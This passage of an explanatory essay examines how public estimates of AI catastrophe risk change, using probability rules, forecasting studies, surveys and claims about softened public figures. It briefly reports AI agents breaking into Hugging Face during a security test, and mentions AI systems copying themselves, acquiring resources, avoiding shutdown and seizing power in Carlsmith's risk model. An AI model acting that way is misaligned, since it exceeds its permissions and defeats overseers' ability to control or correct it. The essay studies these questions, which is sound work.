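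## Real changes of mind, and how much movement is reasonable

If Christiano's one-year estimate really rose from 4% to about 10%, it more than doubled in two months. Some listeners would see that as unreliable and others as keeping up with the news. Probability theory doesn't determine which of them is right, but it does limit how much a reasonable person can expect to change their mind.

### The case for honest updating

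AI changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that many honest estimates should have changed too. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament of when AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) expected it in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone who had a low p(doom) because they thought powerful AI was far off now had a good reason to raise it.

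The evidence also became more concrete. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied in 2023 found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but would have changed their views after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A sceptic who became more worried after that was responding to the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for.

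It would be odd for someone whom AI repeatedly surprised between 2023 and 2026 to keep exactly the same p(doom). But someone who had expected rapid progress had no reason to raise their estimate when it came. Good and bad news can also cancel out. A person who became more worried about the technology and more hopeful about governments might say 15% in both years, even after thinking hard about it in between.

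### What probability theory requires

A reasonable person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone says 20% today but expects to say 30% on average next year, they already believe the evidence will support a higher number, so they should raise their estimate now.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, thinks many people break this rule because future AI doesn't feel real to them yet. His example uses GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. Suppose you think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your p(doom) today should be:

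0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away, so you imagine that your p(doom) would be only 20% if it turned out scary. That gives you a p(doom) of 18% today, which jumps to 50% when GPT-6 turns out scary, as you had expected. Inconsistent odds like these could cost you money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom happens. Today you would happily promise to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 is scary, because you expect to value it at $20 then. But when the time comes, you will value it at $50.

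People sometimes take the rule to mean that nobody can predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Carlsmith points out that this is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper, is 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident. The likely gain of one point is balanced by a 1% chance of losing 99 points:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

Some people should expect to become more worried about AI, even if they think it will probably turn out fine. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, a sign will tell you if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely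 and probably survivable is in the same position, and should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. If their estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when the sign fails to appear, the missing sign can't be the only reason.

The rule also limits how likely a big rise can be. Someone at 20% can have at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. If the chance were 30%, their future estimates would average at least 24% (30% of 80%), even if they fell to zero in every other case. In general, an estimate has at most a one-in-two chance of doubling and a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold.

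The same calculation applies to falls if it uses the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone at 80% has at most a 25% chance of dropping to 20%, since their chance of avoiding catastrophe would have to rise from 20% to 80%. The limit for a drop from 50% to 10% is higher, about 56%, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe only has to rise from 50% to 90%.

Hendrycks's estimate went from about 20% to above 80% in two years. If he meant the same thing by doom both times, and his first estimate was reasonable, he should have put the chance of his estimate rising that far at no more than one in four in 2021, and events with a one-in-four chance happen often.

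### How much back and forth is too much

An estimate can also move too much by repeatedly going up and down. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) found a way to check this without knowing what evidence the person saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the current estimate. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when the person is sure either way.

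The main result of "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" is that the expected movement in a reasonable person's beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. People should change their minds because they are learning something, and learning should, on average, make them more certain.

The proof takes only a few lines. Call today's estimate p and the next one q. We don't know q yet, but its average, written E[q], has to equal p. The expected movement is:

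E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

The expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty at every step, so the totals are equal too. Once everyone knows whether the event happened, no uncertainty is left. The total expected movement from the first estimate, p, to the final answer therefore equals the initial uncertainty, p(1−p).

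Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who tosses two coins and wants two heads. The chance starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two results of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

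Now imagine a commentator who gives 10%, then 50%, then 15% as the chance of the same AI catastrophe by the same date. Her movement is:

0.4² + 0.35² = 0.2825

When she started at 10%, her expected movement over the whole path was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it was at most 0.09 for the part before anyone knows the outcome. She has moved about three times that much, and her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.1275.

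This looks bad for her, but it could easily be bad luck. Movement can't be negative, so if more than about 32% of her possible paths had a movement of at least 0.2825, those paths alone would push the average above 0.09. This argument is called Markov's inequality, and it gives the limit:

0.09 ÷ 0.2825 ≈ 32%

A reasonable person could therefore have up to about a one-in-three chance of moving this much or more. The chance of her exact path is at most about 12%, because someone at 10% has at most a 20% chance of reaching 50%, and then at most a 59% chance of falling to 15%. But almost any exact path looks unlikely afterwards, so it is fairer to count every path with at least as much movement, as the one-in-three figure does.

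### What the test can and can't catch

One person's stated odds have to swing a great deal before the test can show that something is wrong. Using a stricter limit than Markov's, Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. The commentator would have to jump between 10% and 50% eleven times to exceed 1.64. Someone who alternated between 10% and 20%, the range that Hinton and Musk use, would have to switch more than 160 times.

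The test is no better at detecting someone who changes their estimate too little. A reasonable estimate can move towards the truth in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. Amodei's steady numbers may still be a reason to suspect that he isn't revising a careful estimate, but the test alone can't prove it.

Large swings by many people would be much stronger evidence. If 100 people each went from 10% to 50% to 15% for unrelated reasons, their total movement would be 28.25, when we should have expected at most 9. The chance of that much movement is about 3% or less under Augenblick and Rabin's limits on how widely movement can vary.

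People's reasons for changing their minds would have to be unrelated, though, and people who follow AI mostly see the same news. If one alarming discovery takes 100 people from 10% to 50%, and one reassuring discovery brings them back down to 15%, they provide little more evidence than one person would. It would be more suspicious if they all read the same news but changed their estimates at different times.

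Even good forecasters change their estimates somewhat too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the drop in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who changed their estimates a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so changing them a lot seems to be partly a personal habit.

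Answers that vary at random also add movement. Suppose a man's real estimate stays at 20%, but he says 10% or 30% depending on his mood. Each new interview adds 0.02 to his movement on average, so after eight more interviews it reaches 0.16, the total he could expect over the whole path, even though he has learned nothing. This is plausible, since AI Impacts notes that several of the people it lists have said that their numbers vary from day to day or are very rough.

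The test works only if every estimate is for the same event. Scott Aaronson's 2% and 5–50% were for different events, so we can't use the difference between them to judge how he handles evidence. The deadline must also be a fixed date, because "within ten years" ends later with each interview.

The test also doesn't work on predicted dates. A probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, so large swings can suggest that someone is changing their mind more than is reasonable. Dates have no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of predicted values could be reasonable unless we know how uncertain the person was. Hinton's estimate of when AI will match people has moved by decades, but we can't use the test to judge whether that was too much.

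### Carlsmith's revision

Joseph Carlsmith's revision is unusually easy to examine because he published both his reasoning and the exact event. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by taking power from people. He divided this into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

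| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
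| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

The obvious explanation would be that AI had surprised him, but he made the change six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his 2023 essay, he explains that he realised soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He had given advanced AI a 65% chance of arriving, so his 5% implied that once it arrived, the chance of catastrophe would be only:

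5% ÷ 65% ≈ 8%

When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. Keeping the 65% and raising the 8% to 16% would have been enough to put his overall estimate above 10%, at 10.4%.

Carlsmith applies the same rule to himself. In 2021 he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would ever more than double, but it did so within about a year. He wonders whether he really saw enough worrying evidence in that time to justify the change, and allows that he may have. He also gives a simpler explanation, "I was just wrong", and recommends saying "oops" and moving on.

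This is a real change of mind, although it may have involved little news about AI. Probability theory assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, and nobody has. When an estimate moves more than it should have, the old number may have been wrong, and correcting it is the right response. Someone who stays at 5% to look consistent is less reliable than someone who admits a mistake.

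Carlsmith thinks embarrassment and group loyalty stop more people from changing their minds than respect for probability theory does. If he is right, mocking public figures whenever their p(doom) changes will lead them to keep stating the same odds even when their real views have changed.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument could move people's estimates, and it published the results in March 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All 11 sceptics had earlier put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested many of the worried experts.

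The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this strictly as human extinction or a collapse so bad that, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below a million or its economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people with a healthy economy wouldn't count.

The study lasted eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical worried expert spent 31. Both groups read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

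| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried experts, start | Worried experts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the other side's arguments don't seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six said they had been encouraged by how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another went from 25% to 20%. Squaring that change gives a movement of 0.0025, while someone at 25% can expect a total of 0.1875 by the time they learn the answer.

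The worried experts and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they changed their minds so little. They disagreed about more basic things, such as whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust an argument with many steps. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would be better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the typical worried expert expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450.

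They didn't expect the next few years to settle the matter either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points on average. The expected change is small partly because a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

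The researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, also hardly changed either side's views in the larger tournament that came before the study.

If weeks of organised argument usually move informed people's estimates by a few percentage points, a single conversation is unlikely to move a public figure's estimate by 30. When someone's stated odds change that much between two interviews, it is more likely that the question changed, something important happened, or they gave one of the numbers carelessly.

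### Signs of a real change of mind

People who have really changed their minds can usually say why at the time. In October 2026, Gowers explained that until recently he had worried more about climate change than AI, but that he had since agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, learned the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in, and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours. He gave no p(doom), so we can't measure how far he moved, but we can judge whether his reasons were good. A reason given years later, in answer to a question about an old number, is much weaker evidence, because people are good at inventing explanations for what they have already done.

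The reason should also be strong enough to justify the size of the change. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Someone whose p(doom) jumps after one impressive demonstration may be sincere and still have moved too far. If they had expected the demonstration, their old estimate should already have included most of its effect.

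A change is also easier to believe in when the question stayed fixed, as Carlsmith's did, and when other people changed their estimates in response to the same news. Three of the worried experts separately lowered their estimates because governments had begun to take AI seriously, which made it more believable that the news mattered than if only one had. But a change that nobody else is making that month can still be real, because people learn things at different times. Gowers, for example, read the book more than a year after it came out.

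Estimates may also move together because people copy each other. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something important, though wanting to fit in could also play a part. Hinton's usual 10–20% depends heavily on other people's views, so it could move for the same reason.

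## Audience, interest and purpose

People choose their words to suit the listener, and they can do the same with numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 5% and 30% and can't narrow it down. She could say 5% to investors and 25% at a safety conference without lying or changing her opinion. She could widen the gap by talking only about extinction to the investors and about any existential catastrophe at the conference.

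Harford points out that people make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* in which Louis XI of France had decided to execute an astrologer, but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. He chose his answer for its effect on the king, so it was no guide to what he believed.

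### Four ways to change a figure without changing one's mind

| What the speaker does | Effect on the figure | Where it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Softens a high figure to seem reasonable | lower | press interviews, sceptical audiences |
| Raises a figure to alarm people or promote a product | higher | campaigns, fundraising |
| Moves towards the figure that is normal in their group | higher or lower | among colleagues and allies |
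| Uses a number to mean "take this seriously" | stays at one familiar number | anywhere |

Speakers can soften their stated odds without acting in bad faith. A speaker may come across as a crank by saying 60% but sounds like a careful scientist with a concern by saying 5%. A speaker who thinks a high number would cause panic has another reason to give a low one.

A campaigner gets more attention by putting the odds of catastrophe at 30% than at 3%. A company may also gain from a high estimate if investors conclude that a product dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful.

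Different groups consider different numbers normal. At an institute where most people say 50%, a newcomer whose estimate is 5% may say 20% to avoid seeming naive. In a university department where nobody worries about AI, the same person may say 1%. Hinton also adjusts his figure towards other people's, but he does so because he treats their opinions as evidence, while the newcomer just wants to fit in.

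Hinton said in his reply to Huang that he gives a number to show that the risk is serious. This may be why his number barely changes with the event or the deadline. Ten per cent suits this purpose because it is alarming but doesn't sound like a prediction that catastrophe will happen.

### Why nothing corrects the figure

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so somebody can score them. One common method, the Brier score, counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and squares the gap between the forecast and the result. Lower is better. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of rain, and says so, can expect a score of:

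0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If she says 10% to sound calm, or 50% to sound alarming, she can expect to do worse:

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25

A forecaster who is scored or paid for accuracy does best by stating the odds she believes. Podcast guests don't have this incentive, because nobody scores their stated odds of AI catastrophe or pays them for accuracy.

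Scoring forecasts of extinction would actually make them worse. Tetlock's method is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" if the prediction is that everyone dies. Nobody would be left to record the penalty, so only the futures with survivors would count. For someone who believes 30% and says *s*, the expected penalty would be:

0.7 × *s*²

This is lowest when *s* is zero. A forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0% even if she thought extinction was nearly certain.

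Survival wouldn't be much evidence of who was right, either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, and someone who puts it at 1% gives survival a 99% chance. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% estimate.

A bet can partly avoid the problem if the pessimist receives the money now and repays it only if people are still alive. At 5% interest, someone who borrows $100 for ten years repays about $163. A borrower who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be left to collect should be willing to promise up to $181, or 6.1% interest. But people borrow at different rates for many reasons, so a gap of about one percentage point would be hard to interpret.

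Harford describes a more practical check. The AI systems in Tetlock's project also forecast smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, and people would survive to check those forecasts. We might learn something about the larger risks from a good record on the smaller ones. Without such a record, listeners rely on the speaker's job title. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI.

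### Coxon on what people say in private

In his resignation posts, Coxon wrote that the fear among AI developers was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard "the same people express fear privately". *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the passage. Coxon repeated the claim on the BBC that Sunday, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

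Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which a few people say openly what many already think, and others who had been holding back then feel safe to join in.

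Coxon didn't name any of the executives or give a private figure for them. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticises him for providing no emails, screenshots or specific examples. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, according to paddo, though he had worked at OpenAI before that.

Even if everything he wrote is accurate, private fear doesn't imply a higher private p(doom). An executive who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die has good reason to be frightened, and she may give the same 10% to a reporter and to a friend but hide her fear from the reporter.

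Hubinger doesn't fit Coxon's description very well. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) emphasises that he gave his figure on the record and unprompted while still working at Anthropic. He had also written openly in 2023 that his p(doom) was around 80%, so he wasn't waiting for Coxon to go first. He may have softened his 2026 figure for a far larger audience, but the narrower event and shorter deadline could also explain why it was lower.

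### Doom as marketing

Critics suspect that people in the industry exaggerate the danger. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics see such warnings as part of an effort to make AI products seem all-powerful, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes a longer version of the argument, in which public worry leads to regulation that makes new models so expensive to develop that today's leading companies never face real competition. Musk, who owns one of their rivals and gives odds of 10–20% himself, called the reaction to Coxon's post a "psy op".

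Ough also cites the researcher Parker Thayer, who says the accounts that spread Coxon's message in the first minutes after he posted belonged to people who share a network of funders with the AI companies. Two of those funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. According to paddo, 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him.

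All this suggests that somebody planned the publicity, as people with a message normally do, but not that anyone inflated a number. Thayer's theory also conflicts with the theory about protecting the leading companies. He thinks the aim was to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would be unlikely to help an AI company that is about to sell shares.

A desire to sell AI seems an unlikely motive for either Coxon or Hubinger. Coxon gave up his equity, as Axios reported, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

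Musk's and Altman's statements don't fit the theory that companies use p(doom) as advertising, which predicts that their leaders will give higher figures when they need money. Musk gave 10–20% in Riyadh while raising billions for xAI, the same figure he had given seven months earlier. Altman's warnings have become milder as OpenAI has grown into a large business.

A company can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to list their shares, but also that the concern is much older and helped motivate many of the companies' founders. He admits that he may benefit from the fear himself. An interest in a number is a reason to examine the argument for it more closely, but most people who know enough about AI to give an informed estimate have some interest in the answer.

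### Doom as a distraction

Shendruk argues that people who are thinking about extinction may worry less about the harm AI is doing now and who profits from it. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Harford is more concerned that people will forget about nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

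Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies campaigns about AI safety, says some people in AI think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. The article also suggests that the people asking the questions may have interests of their own. Donors who had supported campaigns about existential risk also helped fund AI Impacts, and some researchers suspect this influenced the wording of its survey.

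None of these critics measures whether people paid less attention to other problems when p(doom) was in the news. Even if they did, the complaint would be about the effect of stating the number, because a person who honestly and correctly says 10% can still draw attention away from other important subjects.

### Huang's criticism of Hinton

In September 2026 Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science", and that it wasn't scientific just because it came from a scientist. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he also called such predictions "hurtful", because young people might not go to college if they expect AI to take their jobs. He said AI doomers have a "horrible" track record, and has previously suggested that some of their talk is meant to bring business to cybersecurity companies.

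Huang is right that nobody has measured the risk, and Hinton, who calls such estimates wild guesses, agrees. The lack of data is no reason to think the risk is small, since nobody has measured it at 0.1% either. Doomers may have made bad predictions on other subjects, but any past forecast of extinction that people can check must have failed, because nobody would have survived a correct one. Huang also has an interest, since his company sells the chips that AI developers need and worried governments might restrict them.

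His complaint that the predictions are hurtful has nothing to do with their accuracy, so accepting it would give Hinton a reason to state a lower number, or none at all, without making him any less worried. Criticism like this could therefore produce the careful public language that Coxon described.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

If researchers soften their figures in public, they would probably give higher ones when nobody can quote them by name. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, or research groups in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

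Both questions were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but each specified a different cause.

| Cause | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | about 40% | 30% |

Respondents could choose whether to name their employer, and Bensinger removed their names before he published the answers, so no journalist could attach a number to a person. But the answers weren't fully anonymous, because Bensinger had the names. He also warned that respondents might have given higher figures because they knew he thought the risk was high.

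The survey results surprised people who followed the subject. On *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), where forum users guessed the results in advance, one user expected a mean of 14%, less than half of what Bensinger found on either question. Afterward, a commenter who kept a database of such estimates ranked the results about fourth highest out of roughly 15.

Another commenter thought people might be giving lower figures in public to avoid seeming weird, and had noticed doing something similar. In two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, this commenter had unintentionally given unusually low odds of AI transforming the world within ten years. This is direct evidence of softening, but it comes from one person and concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will be catastrophic.

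Bensinger suggested several reasons why the published estimates might be too low. A scientist who calls a risk likely sounds like a prophet of doom, so it sounds more sober to call it unlikely but worth attention. Pessimists may worry about starting a panic or being accused of it. Few people had published a figure, so the first to do so might have been optimists by chance and encouraged other optimists to speak up.

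The keeper of the database replied that if anonymity had produced the high figures, other anonymous surveys should have found them too. Three earlier ones had found lower figures. One, with 75 respondents, asked about existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse. This covers more than Bensinger's second question, yet the mean answer was 23% and the median 10%.

The question format may have affected the answers. The 75-person survey listed possible answers, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger asked for a probability without listing options.

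The two surveys also reached different people. Five of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave an average of 80% on his second question. Bensinger checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been unusually likely to reply. They made up 15% of the people he wrote to and 19% of those who named an employer, which isn't a big difference.

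But 17 respondents didn't name an employer. Their average on the second question was about 45%, compared with 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. Perhaps people speak more freely when they reveal less about themselves. Or perhaps some of the 17 worked at MIRI. If those from MIRI averaged 80%, like their colleagues, and the rest averaged 28%, the share from MIRI would have to be:

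(44.6 − 27.8) ÷ (80 − 27.8) ≈ 32%

If five or six MIRI staff replied, that is about 60% of those who received the survey, compared with only about a third of everyone else. Without MIRI, the average would be 28%, not far above the 23% in the other survey. We therefore don't need an audience effect to explain most of the gap between the two averages.

Bensinger's own forecast is a reason to be cautious about private impressions. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to an event much like the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who identified themselves as such (58%) did. Some of them may have changed their minds since 2017, but he may also have overestimated how worried his colleagues were. Coxon also relied on what people told him in private.

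### The same speaker with different listeners

We could isolate the effect of an audience only if the same person answered the same question for different listeners in the same month. Few pairs of public answers come close, and none meets all of these conditions.

| Speaker | Answers | Listeners | Main difference besides the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all"; "a strong chance" of ending humanity | readers of X; BBC viewers | the first describes what AI developers believe, the second assumes AI doesn't slow down soon |
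| Hinton, August and September 2026 | estimates are a "wild guess"; 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | CNN viewers; BBC viewers | he gave no new figure to CNN |
| Musk, July and September 2026 | does not dispute 10–20%; 10% | readers of The Economist; the audience of China Media Group | different events, two months apart |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "high risk"; "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | a public lecture; a technology podcast | three years; one year |

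Hinton's caveat to the BBC, which 凤凰网 reports, was much the same as the one he had given CNN, so the two interviews show no sign of an audience effect. Altman was milder in the Senate in 2023 than in an interview that January, but he gave no number either time.

In June 2024, Hinton admitted that he thought the risk was above 50% but avoided saying so. This is still the best evidence of someone holding back a high figure. However, he gave both figures to the same listeners, and said he held back because other people might know something he didn't, not because he might sound foolish.

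Coxon's claim is harder to test because it compares public estimates with private ones. An executive who says 10% to the press and 40% at dinner leaves the same public record as one who says 10% in both places.

Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment that asks everyone the same question in the same week and tells a randomly chosen half that their answers will appear under their names. Bensinger didn't do this, and 44 people would have been too few. The answers to his second question ranged from about 2% to 96%, so a few very worried people in one half could have created a gap between the halves by chance.

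## Figures made up on the spot

Many people who have worried about AI for years may have no p(doom) to soften for an audience, because they make one up only when somebody asks. Hinton, who calls such estimates wild guesses, has more or less said so.

### From a feeling to a number

Suppose a podcast host asks an engineer for her p(doom), and she has never worked one out. She only has a feeling that catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about, which fits 2% as well as 20%.

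Most people asked for their odds of AI catastrophe hear a request for a whole number between 0 and 100. An answer of 0% sounds reckless and 1% sounds unworried, so an interviewee with no figure prepared might look for something higher but well short of 50%. She might pick a round number such as 20%, because 17% would suggest that she had calculated it.

If a podcast guest makes up a figure of 20%, her next interviewer might ask whether she would still give that figure. She might repeat it, partly because she would have to explain a new one. After a few more interviews, she might remember the number better than the feeling behind it. The Economist's editor similarly asked Musk about his earlier figure of 10–20%, and the BBC's Today programme began with Hinton's earlier figure of one in ten.

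Improvised answers may vary at first, then stay the same for years, even when the question changes. Hinton and Musk have each given the same percentages for several different events, which is easier to explain if they remember a number than if they work out a new answer each time.

Rounding makes the numbers even less informative. All the odds quoted above from Hinton, Musk and Amodei are multiples of five, which suggests they were rounded. If someone rounds to the nearest ten, their 50% means 45–55%, but their 10% means 5–15%, a range whose top is three times its bottom. Someone who rounds this way and thinks the odds are 3% has to choose between 0%, which sounds like a claim that catastrophe is impossible, and 10%, which is more than three times their actual estimate.

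### When 50% means "I don't know"

Psychologists noticed that too many people answered 50 in surveys that asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced the excess to open-ended questions, where people could give any number, in the two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. The excess vanished when people were given a scale with the possible answers marked on it. The researchers concluded that some people write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they use to mean that they have no idea.

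Economists who ask people about their expectations find a similar heap of 50s, according to *What can we learn from the fifties?*. A few such answers can distort an average. If 90 people say 2%, and ten who have no idea say 50%, the median is still 2%, but the mean more than triples:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) looked at how to redistribute the excess responses of 50% among the other answers. That can help with a large survey, but not with a single podcast guest's figure.

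Interviewers nearly always ask for a p(doom) as an open-ended question, so someone who answers 50% may have made the figure up on the spot. Mostaque may have done this when he gave 50% over an undefined period. Christiano probably didn't when he said "50-50" in 2023, because he soon published a breakdown that added up to 46%.

Interviewers could use a follow-up question from Bruine de Bruin and Carman's *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012). They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or the person didn't know the chances. They expected 50% to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with little education or skill with numbers. AI researchers have plenty of both, so they may be less likely to say 50% when they don't know, though people who are good with numbers can also have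 no idea of the chances.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and the eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts, also asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same group ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

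| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as a 1-in-X chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000:

2% × 30,000,000 = 600,000

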